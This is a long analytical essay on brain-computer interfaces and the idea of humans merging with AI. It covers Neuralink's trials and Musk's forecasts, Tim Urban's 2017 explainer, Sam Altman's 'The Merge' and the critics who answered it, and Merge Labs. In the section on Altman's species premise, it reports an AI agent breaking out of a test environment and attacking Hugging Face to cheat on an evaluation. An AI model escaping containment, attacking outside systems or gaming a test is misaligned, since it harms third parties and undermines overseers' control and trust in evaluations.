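The device now in trials, the N1, is about the size of an American quarter. On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive one, as Vance describes in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE* magazine. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and used a stick in his mouth to operate a computer. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex. The implant sends its recordings wirelessly to a computer, and Arbaugh can now move a cursor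 and play chess or video games by thinking about the movements.

The number of electrodes in an implant affects how much raw data it collects, but it is a poor guide to how fast the user can communicate. Not all of the N1's 1,024 electrodes have worked. About 400 were providing signals in the second recipient in August 2024, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk put the share of working electrodes in Arbaugh's implant at roughly 10 or 15%, yet Arbaugh could control a cursor well. Card and colleagues' speech system restored conversation with a quarter as many electrodes as the N1 has.

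The operation also falls short of what Musk wanted in 2017. He told Urban that surgeons were too few and too expensive, so implantation would need an automated machine like the ones used for laser eye surgery. He thought the least invasive device might travel through an artery and unfold inside the brain's blood vessels. Neuralink has automated inserting the threads, but a surgeon still has to open the skull.

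Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists two active trials. One, on controlling computers and a robotic arm, is for people with quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury or ALS. The other is for people whose speech is severely impaired by ALS, stroke, spinal cord injury or another condition. Neuralink has not yet begun a trial to restore some vision, which would require the implant to stimulate the brain. So far it has announced such an implant in a blind cat. None of the trials is for healthy people who want a faster connection to AI.

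The number of recipients grew slowly at first, reaching three by January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). According to Reuters, Neuralink said it had reached 12 by September 2025 and 21 by January 2026. The company put the total at more than 30 in November 2026, when it announced its pivotal trial, LINK. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has authorised only the trial and that the implant remains experimental.

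### The speech trial and the Grok demonstration

In September 2026, Neuralink released a video of a man with ALS in its speech trial, VOICE, using the implant to tell his partner "I love you". According to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026), he started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it, and the system spoke the words aloud. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) identifies him as the trial's third participant.

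A demonstration the following month came closer to Musk's vision. Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*, reported on 30 October that Grok had begun to receive commands from the brain. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, explains that a participant in the speech trial silently said "Hey Neuralink", followed by an instruction, and a Grok agent carried out the task on a computer. He also telephoned his wife in a synthesised voice and entered text in applications without a keyboard. The new decoder detects from neural activity when a person wants to speak, which is an improvement for someone who can barely move, because earlier versions required users to press a button to start and stop decoding.

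Neuralink called the demonstration an early example of how brain interfaces will let people work with AI directly. It was direct in that the man didn't have to speak or move. Otherwise, he used Grok like any voice assistant. He called it with a set phrase, gave it an instruction that a healthy person could have spoken aloud, and left it to do the work. Grok was still what Musk calls "other", something the man could offload a task to. The implant carried his words out of his brain but put nothing from Grok into it.

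The demonstration is also relevant to Musk's hope that no large corporation would monopolise AI. The implant came from one company Musk founded and the AI from another. Neuralink could support other AI models later, but a person whose brain was connected to AI in this way would still depend on the companies supplying the implant and the AI, rather than owning a share of the world's intelligence.

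There is better evidence that the implant might outperform the body at a narrow task. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reported in October that Neuralink had trained an AI model on 50,000 hours of brain signals. The model let users make the cursor jump across the screen and control the cursor faster than able-bodied people, and calibration took a fraction of the time. Musk had told Fridman that Neuralink would try to give paralysed people faster communication than healthy people have, because "while we're in there, why not?" Faster cursor control is a step towards that, though a cursor can only select from what is on the screen.

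### Musk's forecasts and the results

Musk has given enough dates to compare with the record. The table shows where his main forecasts stood in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 2017: a product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years | Missed; the implant is still experimental |
| 2017: use by people without disabilities in about 8 to 10 years, or 2025 to 2027 | Not met so far; current trials are for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment |
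| 2018: a brain implant for symbiosis with AI, "probably on the order of a decade" away | Due around 2028 |
| August 2024: ten people with implants by the end of the year | Missed; there were three in January 2025 |
| August 2024: perhaps a megabit a second within five years, far faster than speech or typing | Due in 2029 |
| January 2025: about 20 to 30 more implants that year | Narrowly missed; the total rose from 3 to 21 by late January 2026 |

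Musk's early medical forecast was the least accurate. He expected a product on the market by 2021, but Neuralink had not yet put an implant in a person by then. He also told Axios that implants could immediately be used to carry signals around a damaged spinal cord and restore full use of the limbs. The N1 lets paralysed people operate devices, but it does not restore movement. The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were for patient numbers, which are easier to predict, and the error was smaller in 2025.

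The forecast about people without disabilities matters most to the argument for merging. Musk said in 2017 that it depended on regulators and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities. His range ends in 2027, so the forecast has not quite expired. But he told Fridman that Neuralink should consider augmentation for healthy people only after thousands of patients had used the implant for years with minimal risk. Just over 30 people have received one, the first less than three years ago. By Musk's test, Neuralink cannot responsibly offer the N1 to healthy people by the end of 2027.

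The deadline for the megabit forecast is 2029, but 快科技 reported that Musk conceded in September 2026 that current devices fall far short of the high-bandwidth interface he imagines and mostly prove that the technology works. A delay is more serious for Musk's argument than it would be for a company that aimed only to treat paralysis, because he wanted the link to be ready before superintelligence had advanced too far, and he has always maintained that AI development would not pause in the meantime.

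## Tim Urban's explainer of Neuralink

Musk presented much of his 2017 case for symbiosis through Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. On 28 March, hours after the press revealed that Neuralink existed, Musk wrote on Twitter that a long piece about it would appear on the blog "in about a week", according to IBTimes UK's *Neuralink* (2017). Urban published *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which is about 38,000 words long, on 20 April. It was the first full public account of what the company wanted to do and why.

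Urban had already written at similar length about Tesla and SpaceX, after Musk came across the blog and got in touch. In an interview for Heleo, he said that Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, had offered him the same access to the new company, and that he met Musk and seven other founders several times. He said he had never taken money from Musk or signed an agreement with him. The company read the draft before publication, but only to catch errors and trade secrets. Urban also said he probably wouldn't have written about Neuralink if he had been going to be really critical of it.

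The explainer is therefore good evidence of what Musk and his team thought in 2017, but weaker evidence that they were right. Urban doesn't claim to be an expert. He told Y Combinator (2018) that his knowledge of a subject is usually two or three out of ten when he starts and five or six when he stops, and that he then tries to make learning the same material more enjoyable for readers. For this subject he also talked to about a dozen neuroscientists and to Ramez Naam, who wrote the *Nexus* novels about brain interfaces.

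### The order of the six parts

Urban compares knowledge to a tree and says a reader needs the trunk before the branches. He starts with a history of communication, from the first nervous systems to the internet. He then covers the anatomy of the brain, existing brain interfaces, and the engineering problems facing Neuralink. In the fifth part, he imagines life with a perfected interface. He doesn't explain why Musk thinks people should merge with AI until the sixth part, "The Great Merger".

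This order makes the argument easier to follow and accept. Before Urban discusses merging with AI, he tells readers that humanity already works as one organism, that their phones are already part of them, and that each advance in communication has brought brains closer to direct contact. Joining with an AI then looks like the next stage of a very old process. Readers who started with the sixth part might ask sooner why protection from a computer program should require an implant.

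Urban acknowledges that the engineering is hard. He imagines a brain enlarged 1,000 times, so that its cortex, spread flat, would measure six Manhattan blocks along each side. A cubic metre of this cortex, equivalent to a cubic millimetre of a real one, would contain 40,000 marble-sized neurons and more than 20 million connections. He quotes the neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, who reckons that if everything there is to know about the brain were a mile, researchers would have walked about three inches.

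Urban then argues for optimism by comparing the Pilot ACE, a computer from 1950, with the iPhone 7 and asking what today's implants might become after similar progress. This assumes that implants can improve the way computers did. Engineers improved computers largely by fitting more transistors onto a chip, but an implant also has to survive for decades in living tissue that reacts to it as a foreign body. Urban lists this problem himself and answers that people have always failed to foresee some technology that later became common. That is true, but it doesn't help predict which of today's improbable technologies will arrive.

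### The Human Colossus and the Computer Colossus

Urban calls humanity, seen as a single organism, the Human Colossus, and he begins its story with language. Someone who falls ill after eating a berry can warn the tribe, and the warning can outlive the person who gave it. Over generations, such lessons add up to what Urban calls a tower of knowledge. He says that even Einstein, raised alone in the woods, could not have invented the bow and arrow. Writing let people store knowledge outside their own memories, and cheap printed books combined the knowledge of different regions. Urban argues that with mass communication, humanity began to act as one body, with shared knowledge as its brain and each person's brain like a nerve or muscle fibre.

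Urban calls the worldwide network that computers formed in the early 1990s the Computer Colossus. He describes the internet as the Human Colossus's first real nervous system, because it let information travel between any two points almost instantly. It also gave billions of people access to the whole tower of human knowledge. In 2017 the Computer Colossus could store and process information but, in Urban's view, could not yet think. He expected people to keep working until it could, when it would become a giant in its own right.

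In the last part, Urban supports this history with a thought experiment. An alien visits three planets that match Earth in 10 million BC, 50,000 BC and 2017, and reports intelligent life only on the third. Yet a baby from the second planet could grow up as a normal person on the third. The people on these two planets are equally intelligent but differ in the knowledge they inherit.

This account of where human power comes from is convincing, but it supports the case for brain implants less than Urban suggests. He points out that people talking face to face are still using a 50,000-year-old technology. Humanity therefore got from the second planet to the third without conversation getting much faster. Writing and printing made words last longer and reach more people. On this evidence, storage and reach have mattered more than the bandwidth of any one person's connection.

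Urban also uses the Colossus to explain why nobody will stop the development of AI. He says economic forces give the Colossus a "core motivation" to create value, so it builds new technology as fast as possible, whether or not that is safe. In his account, Musk trains it like a dog, with a profitable new industry as the treat. Tesla did this for electric cars, and Neuralink is supposed to do it for brain interfaces. Urban is right that competition pushes companies to move quickly, but humanity as a whole has no motives. Particular executives, investors and governments decide whether to build AI. The idea of a single giant, which has much in common with Teilhard's noosphere and Russell's global brain, makes their choices look inevitable.

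### The network arithmetic

Urban uses Metcalfe's law to explain why innovation sped up once people gathered in cities. The law holds that the value of a telecommunications network is proportional to the square of its number of users. The reasoning is that n people can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to half of n² when n is large.

He then says that three people can have four different conversations, five people 26, and twenty people 1,048,555. His sums are correct, but they don't follow Metcalfe's law. He has counted every possible group of two or more people:

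2ⁿ − n − 1

Each of n people can be either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. One of these is empty and n contain a single person, so they don't count as conversations. For twenty people, that leaves 1,048,576 − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555 possible conversations. Reed's law, named after the computer scientist David Reed, is based on this count. It holds that the value of a network where people can form groups grows in proportion to 2ⁿ.

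| People | Possible pairs (Metcalfe) | Possible groups (Reed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Most of those million groups will never meet, because people don't have enough time or attention. Each of the twenty people belongs to 524,287 of them, and spending one minute with each group would take 364 days without sleep. In a network of thirty people, it would take more than a thousand years.

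A faster link between brains would help only a little. Urban imagines a couple sharing the equivalent of a five-minute discussion in 30 seconds, ten times as fast. At that speed, a person could hold one-to-one conversations with ten times as many people. But the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each newcomer, so by Reed's count the speedup would offset the groups added by only about three extra people. Both laws also depend on how many people a network connects, not how fast they communicate, and the internet already connects most of those who might buy an implant. The laws give some reason to think that a bigger network offers more chances for useful exchange, but no evidence that a group of connected people would think well together, let alone as one mind.

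### The whole-brain interface

A whole-brain interface, which Urban calls a "wizard hat", is an imagined device that would let essentially every neuron communicate with the outside world. It would connect the wearer wirelessly to computers and to other people's brains, and using it would feel as effortless as thinking. To show why people might want one, Urban includes a chart by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, who estimates that people think at 30 bits a second, faster than they can express themselves.

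Urban's examples go beyond faster typing. A woman on a hike could let her husband at home see what she saw and feel the breeze. A surgeon could feel her scalpel as an eleventh finger, and if the operation went wrong, a more experienced colleague could take control of her hands. Cerf suggested that people might enjoy the experience of eating chocolate cake while their bodies received something more nutritious.

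Urban and Naam divided access to knowledge into four levels. At the first, a person who wants a fact sees the answer as text in the mind's eye. At the second, the person knows the answer a moment later, as if remembering it. At the third, facts arrive so smoothly that the person can't tell whether they came from the brain or the cloud. At the fourth, the person could download *Moby Dick*, understand it as well as if they had read it, and have opinions about its themes. Naam thought all four were possible in principle, but the fourth would take a very long time, if it ever came.

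The levels differ in kind as well as in difficulty. The first is a search engine without a screen. The fourth would require a device to change a brain the way reading a long novel does, and the result would presumably be different for each person. The existing devices Urban describes are far from being able to do this. A typical cochlear implant sends sound to the auditory nerve through about 16 electrodes, and he estimates that matching the richness of normal hearing would take 3,500.

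### Using AI and being AI

Urban finds two meanings in Musk's phrase "digital tertiary layer". One is the hardware, which he thinks people can imagine fairly easily as a phone moved inside the head. The other is the information passing through that hardware, including the output of a personal AI running in the cloud. In Urban's sense, a person would *be* AI, rather than just use it, if they experienced its answer to a question as their own thought instead of as a reply from something else. He compares this to hunger. The limbic system produces the feeling, but people say "I'm hungry", and he thinks they would likewise say "I got it" when their AI solved a problem.

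Urban uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people to explain the case for merging. OpenAI was supposed to ensure that AI was made by and for the people. A car or a factory machine belongs to people automatically, but a machine more intelligent than its owners might not serve them. Musk's solution, as Urban presents it, is for people to *be* the AI, which would make it "of the people" as well.

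Urban says he could grasp this idea only for moments at a time. At first he kept imagining a separate system whose voice he could hear in his head. One night, while rereading Musk's words, it "suddenly clicked" for him. The next day he tried to explain it to a friend and left them both confused. He compares this to briefly finding it intuitive that time slows down for someone moving very fast. He describes himself as somewhere between believing the idea and taking Musk's word for it, and says he is inclined to listen because Musk "knows how to colonize Mars".

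The admission leaves the most important step in the argument dependent on Musk's authority. Experiments have convinced physicists that time slows down, however strange it feels, but nobody has shown that a fast enough connection would make an AI part of a person. The comparison with hunger doesn't show this either, because hunger comes from the person's own brain, which no company can update or switch off. An AI in the cloud might feel like part of the user and still do what its operator wanted.

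Urban did not treat merging as the only answer to dangerous AI. In the Y Combinator interview, published less than a year later, he wanted society to treat a breakthrough in AI safety as heroic so that the most capable people would compete to make one, which would not require anyone to have an implant.

### Hive minds, hacking and altered beliefs

Urban asked the experts he interviewed whether people who could think together might lose their individuality and become a hive mind, and nearly all of them expected the opposite. He reports that people could act as one when it suited them, and that technology has so far given them more ways to be individuals. Musk also assured him that nobody could read a person's thoughts unless that person chose to send them.

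The record of earlier technology is only modestly reassuring, because telephones and the internet left people's unspoken thoughts private. Urban's answer is also hard to reconcile with his opening, which says that people gain their power by serving as nerves and muscle fibres in a larger body, and that better communication makes them work more like one organism.

Urban briefly discusses the dangers of the wizard hat. Trolls and terrorist recruiters would have new ways to reach people. Computers crash, and a user couldn't replace their head as they would a broken device. Hackers might steal thoughts and memories. In what he calls the scariest paragraph in the post, Urban warns that they might also insert thoughts, changing how someone votes or making them want to do something terrible, without the victim ever knowing.

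Urban replies that cars, planes and the internet have all harmed people, yet hardly anyone would give them up. He expects a large "brain security" industry to appear, and bets that people with wizard hats wouldn't consider coming back to 2017. But that bet doesn't address the case that frightens him most, in which hackers change what people believe and want. Such hackers could also make their victims content, so the victims' satisfaction would prove nothing. The danger is greatest at the third level of access, where users can't tell their own memories from information in the cloud. An AI would have to be about as seamlessly integrated to feel like part of the self.

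Urban also relies on history selectively. He expects brain interfaces to do more good than harm, as earlier inventions did, but later asks why anyone would expect the normal rules to apply to a machine that can think. The wizard hat is supposed to connect people to such a machine, so his doubts about AI should apply to the interface too.

### How long the wizard hat might take

Urban measured progress by the number of neurons researchers could record at once, about 500 in 2017. If that number doubled every 18 months, as the number of transistors on a chip once did, it would reach a million in 2034. But the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording had found that it doubled only every 7.4 years. At that rate, researchers would be able to record a million neurons near the end of this century and the whole brain in about 2225. Neuralink hoped to find a breakthrough that would bring the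 pace closer to that of computer chips.

The people Urban interviewed disagreed widely about timing. Naam thought it might take 50 years, rather than Musk's eight to ten, for people to start getting implants for reasons other than disability, and longer for most people to have one, though he said he hoped he was wrong. One neuroscientist predicted that Urban would have a whole-brain interface in his lifetime. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said he would be disappointed if 25 years passed without "some progress towards thinking things to computers".

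They disagree partly because they were predicting different things. Zuckerberg's test was so easy to meet that a handful of paralysed people already have, including the user of Card and colleagues' speech implant. Naam's forecast is the most damaging to Musk's plan. If healthy people only begin to adopt implants in about 2067, the technology will almost certainly come too late for Musk's purpose.

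### Early reactions

The press treated the explainer as a company announcement. *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (Toh, 2017) reported Musk's forecasts the next day. The Kurzweil Library's *Elon Musk wants to enhance us as superhuman cyborgs* (2017) opened with an imagined scene set in 2021, in which a quadriplegic woman receives an injection of a million "neural lace" particles, and presented it as the first public step in Musk's business plan. Musk had forecast only a medical product by 2021, and Urban had described tiny sensors scattered through the cortex as one of several ideas from other research.

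An essay in Scientific American called the explainer "brilliant" and Urban a "genius", but warned against either dismissing Neuralink's idea or embracing it uncritically. Many of the blog's readers were delighted, and one called the post "a masterpiece".

Antonio Regalado was much harsher in MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*. He objected that Musk never explained how he would get from the crude recordings then possible to the wizard hat, and he dismissed the timeline as "pure malarkey". He compared Neuralink to NeuroPace, which began work on an implant to control epileptic seizures in 1997 and won approval in 2013. The same 16 years would take Neuralink to 2032, and NeuroPace was treating a serious illness for which brain surgery was already common. Regalado's doubts about implants for healthy people have held up so far.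 He did find part of the symbiosis idea plausible. Implants that let paralysed people type already worked better when software completed their words, and he thought Musk might be imagining a similar tool for completing thoughts.

The critic Doug Hill focused more on Urban's judgement than on the engineering. On his blog, The Question Concerning Technology, he complained that readers had to get through 32,000 words before learning how Neuralink might protect them from AI, and that Urban wrote only 321 words about the dangers of the wizard hat. Hill concluded that Neuralink was both Musk's defence against AI and his surrender to it. He also noticed that the wizard hat in Urban's drawings matched the one Mickey Mouse wears in *Fantasia* as an apprentice who unleashes magic he can't control.

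*More criticism of Neuralink* (Freethought Blogs, 2017) endorsed Regalado's criticism, and its readers argued about who was responsible for the hype. One thought Musk had disguised a press strategy as an independent blog post, and another thought Urban had pushed a fairly realistic team into wild speculation. Urban's account partly supports both views. Musk's office approached Urban, and Musk supplied the argument for merging with AI. But Urban says that getting the engineers to make predictions about life in 2052 was like "pulling teeth", and he took many of the more extravagant scenes from Naam and Cerf, who were not on Neuralink's founding team.

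## Sam Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge"

In October 2016, the month Johnson announced his $100 million commitment to Kernel, *The New Yorker* published a profile of Sam Altman, who was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and ran OpenAI with Musk. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports that he told the magazine "the merge has begun". "The merge" is a Silicon Valley name for the joining of humans and machines. Altman thought it was the best outcome available, because without it "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He said he would love what he called the "full-on-crazy version", in which people upload their brains to the cloud. Two years later he signed up with a start-up called Nectome, hoping it could digitise his brain when he dies.

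Altman was also preparing for worse outcomes. In a passage that SFist (2016) quoted from the profile, he listed "A.I. that attacks us" among the ways his friends thought the world might end. He kept guns, gold and gas masks, and had land on the California coast that he could fly to.

Altman developed the idea in December 2017 in "The Merge", an essay that later gave the company Merge Labs its name. He only sketched most of his reasons because the essay is under 800 words long, compared with the 38,000 words Urban took to explain Musk's plan.

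### The steps of the argument

Most guesses Altman had heard put the merge, or the year when something more intelligent overtakes people, between 2025 and 2075. People used to call this the singularity, but that word suggests a single moment, and Altman expected a gradual process that would be hard to notice. Alex Hudson replied on his blog that month, pointing out that the two words mean different things. A singularity happens when machines improve so fast that predicting the future becomes pointless, whether or not people improve too. In a merge, human intelligence also speeds up, which assumes that the machines will want to bring people with them.

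Altman believed the merge had begun a few years earlier. He wrote that phones directed what people did and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He added that no single person still understood the algorithms behind these services. In his view, AI was changing people, who were improving it in turn, and it was also finding ways to build better chips.

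Altman wrote that this process "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. He said superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't show when each will arrive or in what order, and a merge that depends on brain interfaces won't help if superhuman AI arrives decades before the interfaces do.

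Altman expected the merge sooner than most people did, because computer hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially. He called the combination a double exponential, which is a mistake. If one quantity grows at rate a and the other at rate b, multiplying them gives

eᵃᵗ × eᵇᵗ = e⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ᵗ

where t is time. The rates add up, but the result is an ordinary exponential. If each quantity doubled every two years, for instance, their product would double every year and grow about a thousandfold in ten. In a double exponential the exponent itself grows exponentially: 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ has 309 digits by the time t reaches ten. AI progress might come closer to that if AI kept shortening the time it took to improve AI, but steady growth in hardware and staff would not be enough.

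Altman wanted a merge because he believed that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He wrote that people should therefore want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

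### Electrodes, chatbots and uploaded brains

Altman interviewed Musk in September 2016 and heard him say that a fast connection to the cortex would help solve the control problem. Musk complained that people communicated with machines too slowly. "The Merge" does not discuss bandwidth, and Altman complained instead that machines had too much influence over people. He saw electrodes in the brain as only one way to merge, and wrote that people could also "become really close friends with a chatbot".

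Across the essay and his 2016 remarks, Altman used "merge" to describe a friendship with a chatbot, a habit of checking a phone, a brain implant and the transfer of a mind to a computer. A person could have any of these without the others. Some would also be easier to undo than others. A user can delete an app in seconds, but removing an implant takes surgery, and nobody knows whether an uploaded mind would be the same person.

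A merge in this loose sense would also probably not prevent the conflict Altman feared. Rivals for something only one can have stop fighting if they become a single party or come to want compatible things. Friendship with a chatbot guarantees neither, since the person and the chatbot remain separate and millions of people could be fond of a system that was working against them. An implant would connect a person to an AI without making their aims agree. Uploaded people would run on the same kind of hardware as AI, but they could still fight it, just as humans fight each other despite belonging to one species.

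In Altman's account, the rivalry would end because everyone on the team cares about everyone else. But an AI that cared about people would be safe whether or not they merged with it, and one that didn't would be dangerous to merge with.

### The species premise

Altman gives no argument for his premise that AI will want to dominate the planet. Animals compete for food, territory and mates because evolution favoured those that did. AI has no such history, and Altman writes that the algorithms "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for". By that description, AI would compete for dominance only if someone gave it a goal that led it to do so.

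Such a goal need not include dominance, since control over computers and money helps with many tasks. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Altman said that month that people were now "in the singularity". But the analyst Brian Jackson said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the agent was still trying to complete a task people had assigned, and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down. The incident is evidence that AI can harm people's interests without aiming to rule them. Better goals and stronger controls would address that danger more directly than a merge.

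Calling AI a species also suggests that all AI systems would be on one side and all people on the other. Rival companies and governments build these systems and give them different goals, so a person joined to one AI might fight a person joined to another. Musk hoped such rivals would keep each other in check, but Altman's single team would have no outside rival to restrain it.

Even an AI that wanted dominance would need a reason to share it with humans. Altman warns that AI might find the differences between humans and bonobos "barely worth discussing". If so, it is hard to explain why an AI would want to merge with humans, since humans have shown no interest in merging with bonobos.

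### Has the merge begun?

Altman presents the merge as humanity's best hope, but his examples of its early stage are complaints about addictive software. He wrote that he was "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to resist it. In a footnote, he predicted that "attention hacking" would be the sugar epidemic of his generation, and said he was angry and unhappy more often and could only wistfully remember having an attention span.

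He could reply that only a *successful* merge is worth having, but he never described one, saying only that people still had to work out what it would look like. In his own examples, software became very close to its users without caring about their well-being, which members of his team were supposed to do. He was still struggling with such software in 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he got "addicted" to the app while researching it for OpenAI's video product Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. He dealt with the problem by deleting the app, which meant ending the merge if using a feed counts as merging.

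Hudson denied that the merge had begun. He argued that using a tool, or even deferring to one, is not merging with it. People trust calculators to do sums they can't do themselves, and if using tools were enough, crows would already have begun to merge with theirs. He also thought that social media had worsened problems that had long been developing, such as political polarisation. This is a good answer to Altman's examples, although a feed, unlike a calculator, adjusts itself to influence the person using it.

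The signs Hudson would accept are less convincing. He proposed looking for technical progress made without human involvement, such as AI that discovered new materials, made existing hardware much more efficient or designed its own manufacturing methods. He noted that computers had done little to speed up mathematics, but that has changed. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, sooner than Altman had expected. However, such progress is evidence that AI is overtaking people, and it would be just as likely if no merge ever happened.

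### Extinction, fate and coordination

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, thinks the essay accepts that outcome. In the Truthdig article, Torres argues that AI cannot become biological, so people could join its species only by becoming digital. Digital minds would no longer be human, so in Torres's view humanity would disappear whether it merged or not. But Altman's essay presents merging as a way to avoid fading away, and it doesn't mention uploading. To make up for that omission, Torres relies on the 2016 remarks and a 2026 interview in which Altman said that winning would mean "people crazy uplevel".

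Torres's stronger objection is that Altman doesn't explain how poor people would get to merge, or what would happen to those who refused. If conflict is certain without a merge, the people who refuse are in the most danger, so the choice to merge is hardly free.

Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, agreed with Altman that the merge was under way and urged people to resist it. Torres cites a Common Sense Media study in which 72% of American teenagers used AI for companionship, and suggests that students who rely on chatbots to think might experience losing access to them as a reversible form of brain damage. In the Truthdig article, however, Torres had doubted that being best friends with an AI was a true merge. Altman's loose definition makes it hard for his critics, too, to say what counts as a merge.

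The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes Altman's mixture of struggle and fate, and likens his team of all humans and machines to the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who absorb everyone they meet. It also suggests that advanced technology might lead people to fuse with each other, leaving fewer persons. Its examples, such as a Greg Egan story in which two lovers become one digital being, are science fiction and so aren't evidence that this will happen. But they expose a gap in Altman's essay, which doesn't say whether people would remain separate, as they must to care about each other's well-being.

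Altman was less fatalistic than the phrase "cannot be stopped" suggests. He ended the essay by asking the whole world to take the merge more seriously, because people would need worldwide coordination and it is slow. The two positions are consistent if coordination can affect how and when AI arrives but can't prevent its arrival. He said something similar in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported his view that pacing AI is not the same as stopping it, and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

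Eight days later, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. He called for common standards for testing AI and keeping it under human oversight, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. The day before the speech, President Trump had said that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had also both released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Still, if a company can choose to slow down, the speed of AI development is partly up to people like Altman.

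### Dean Ball's sympathetic reading

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, defended a milder version of the merge in "Humanity's Next Leap", published in *Hyperdimensional* in early 2024. He sees merging as a matter of degree and thinks people began long ago. Writing changed the mind without surgery by letting people examine their own thoughts and follow longer chains of reasoning. Ball expected the next steps to come mostly from wearable devices. He pointed to earphones that already edit surrounding sounds, and imagined an AI using brain signals to find connections between ideas that the wearer had missed.

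This makes a gradual merge more plausible and gives it a benefit that Altman's examples lack. But writing has no goals, so its history can't show that joining with AI would prevent a conflict. Ball has a different concern. He thinks people will probably need to augment their brains to keep up with the information and complexity AI produces, though he admits nobody knows whether augmentation will work.

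Ball believes that each person has the right to decide whether and how to merge, and he is wary of early regulation. He worries most that refusing may become impossible, since people who merge could easily outcompete those who don't. He concludes that governments may eventually have to protect people who opt out. Altman feared a struggle between humans and AI, but on Ball's account unenhanced humans could lose to enhanced ones first.

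### What Altman kept and dropped in "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Gentle Singularity*. He still held that "the merge happens slowly" and that progress was exponential, but he brought back the word "singularity" and now expected it to arrive "bit by bit". He left out the war between species and the prospect of humanity fading away. He listed brain interfaces among the wonders that might follow by 2035 and called them "high-bandwidth", which he had not done in 2017. He expected some people to "plug in" and many to go on living much as before.

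For safety, Altman now proposed solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, instead of merging with AI. He cited social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. In 2017 he had cited the same feeds as evidence that the merge had begun. The new description fits his complaints much better, and it places the problem in what the software optimizes for, which a closer connection between people and software would not correct.

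He also wrote that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and "don't care very much about machines". He saw this as an advantage that would keep human work valuable. This view is hard to reconcile with a team on which humans and AI all care about each other, or with merging by befriending a chatbot.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, doubted that there would be a merge. His example was chess. After computers began beating people, a person and a computer working together could for a short time beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people may stay useful longer in other work. The example is still a serious problem for Ball's hope of keeping up, because a merged person stays competitive only while the human part contributes something. Mowshowitz also questioned Altman's assurance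 that plugging in would be optional. Refusing might be like living without a phone or a computer, only far worse. But if AI did every job better by itself, people who refused might not lose much.

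## Merge Labs and the new companies of 2025 and 2026

Merge Labs, named after Altman's essay, launched on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and other investors. It plans to use ultrasound to read activity across most of the brain. Two smaller companies have related aims. Conduit is training AI models to turn signals recorded outside the skull into text, and Subsense hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose.

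Musk has tried to persuade healthy people to have brain surgery mostly by promising far greater speed. The new companies hope to make the surgery unnecessary, in which case a more modest benefit might be enough to persuade people.

### How Merge Labs formed

Three of the six founders came from business. Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig knew each other through World, an identity-verification project that Blania runs and Altman has backed. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, they consulted scientists across the field and decided that no existing approach would achieve their goals.

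The other three are researchers. Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, is known for imaging and controlling cells deep in the body without light. Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that develops ultrasound interfaces for people with brain injuries and diseases. Its backers included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who committed $14 million, according to Convergent Research. The journalist who wrote Core Memory's article introduced Norman to Altman around September 2024.

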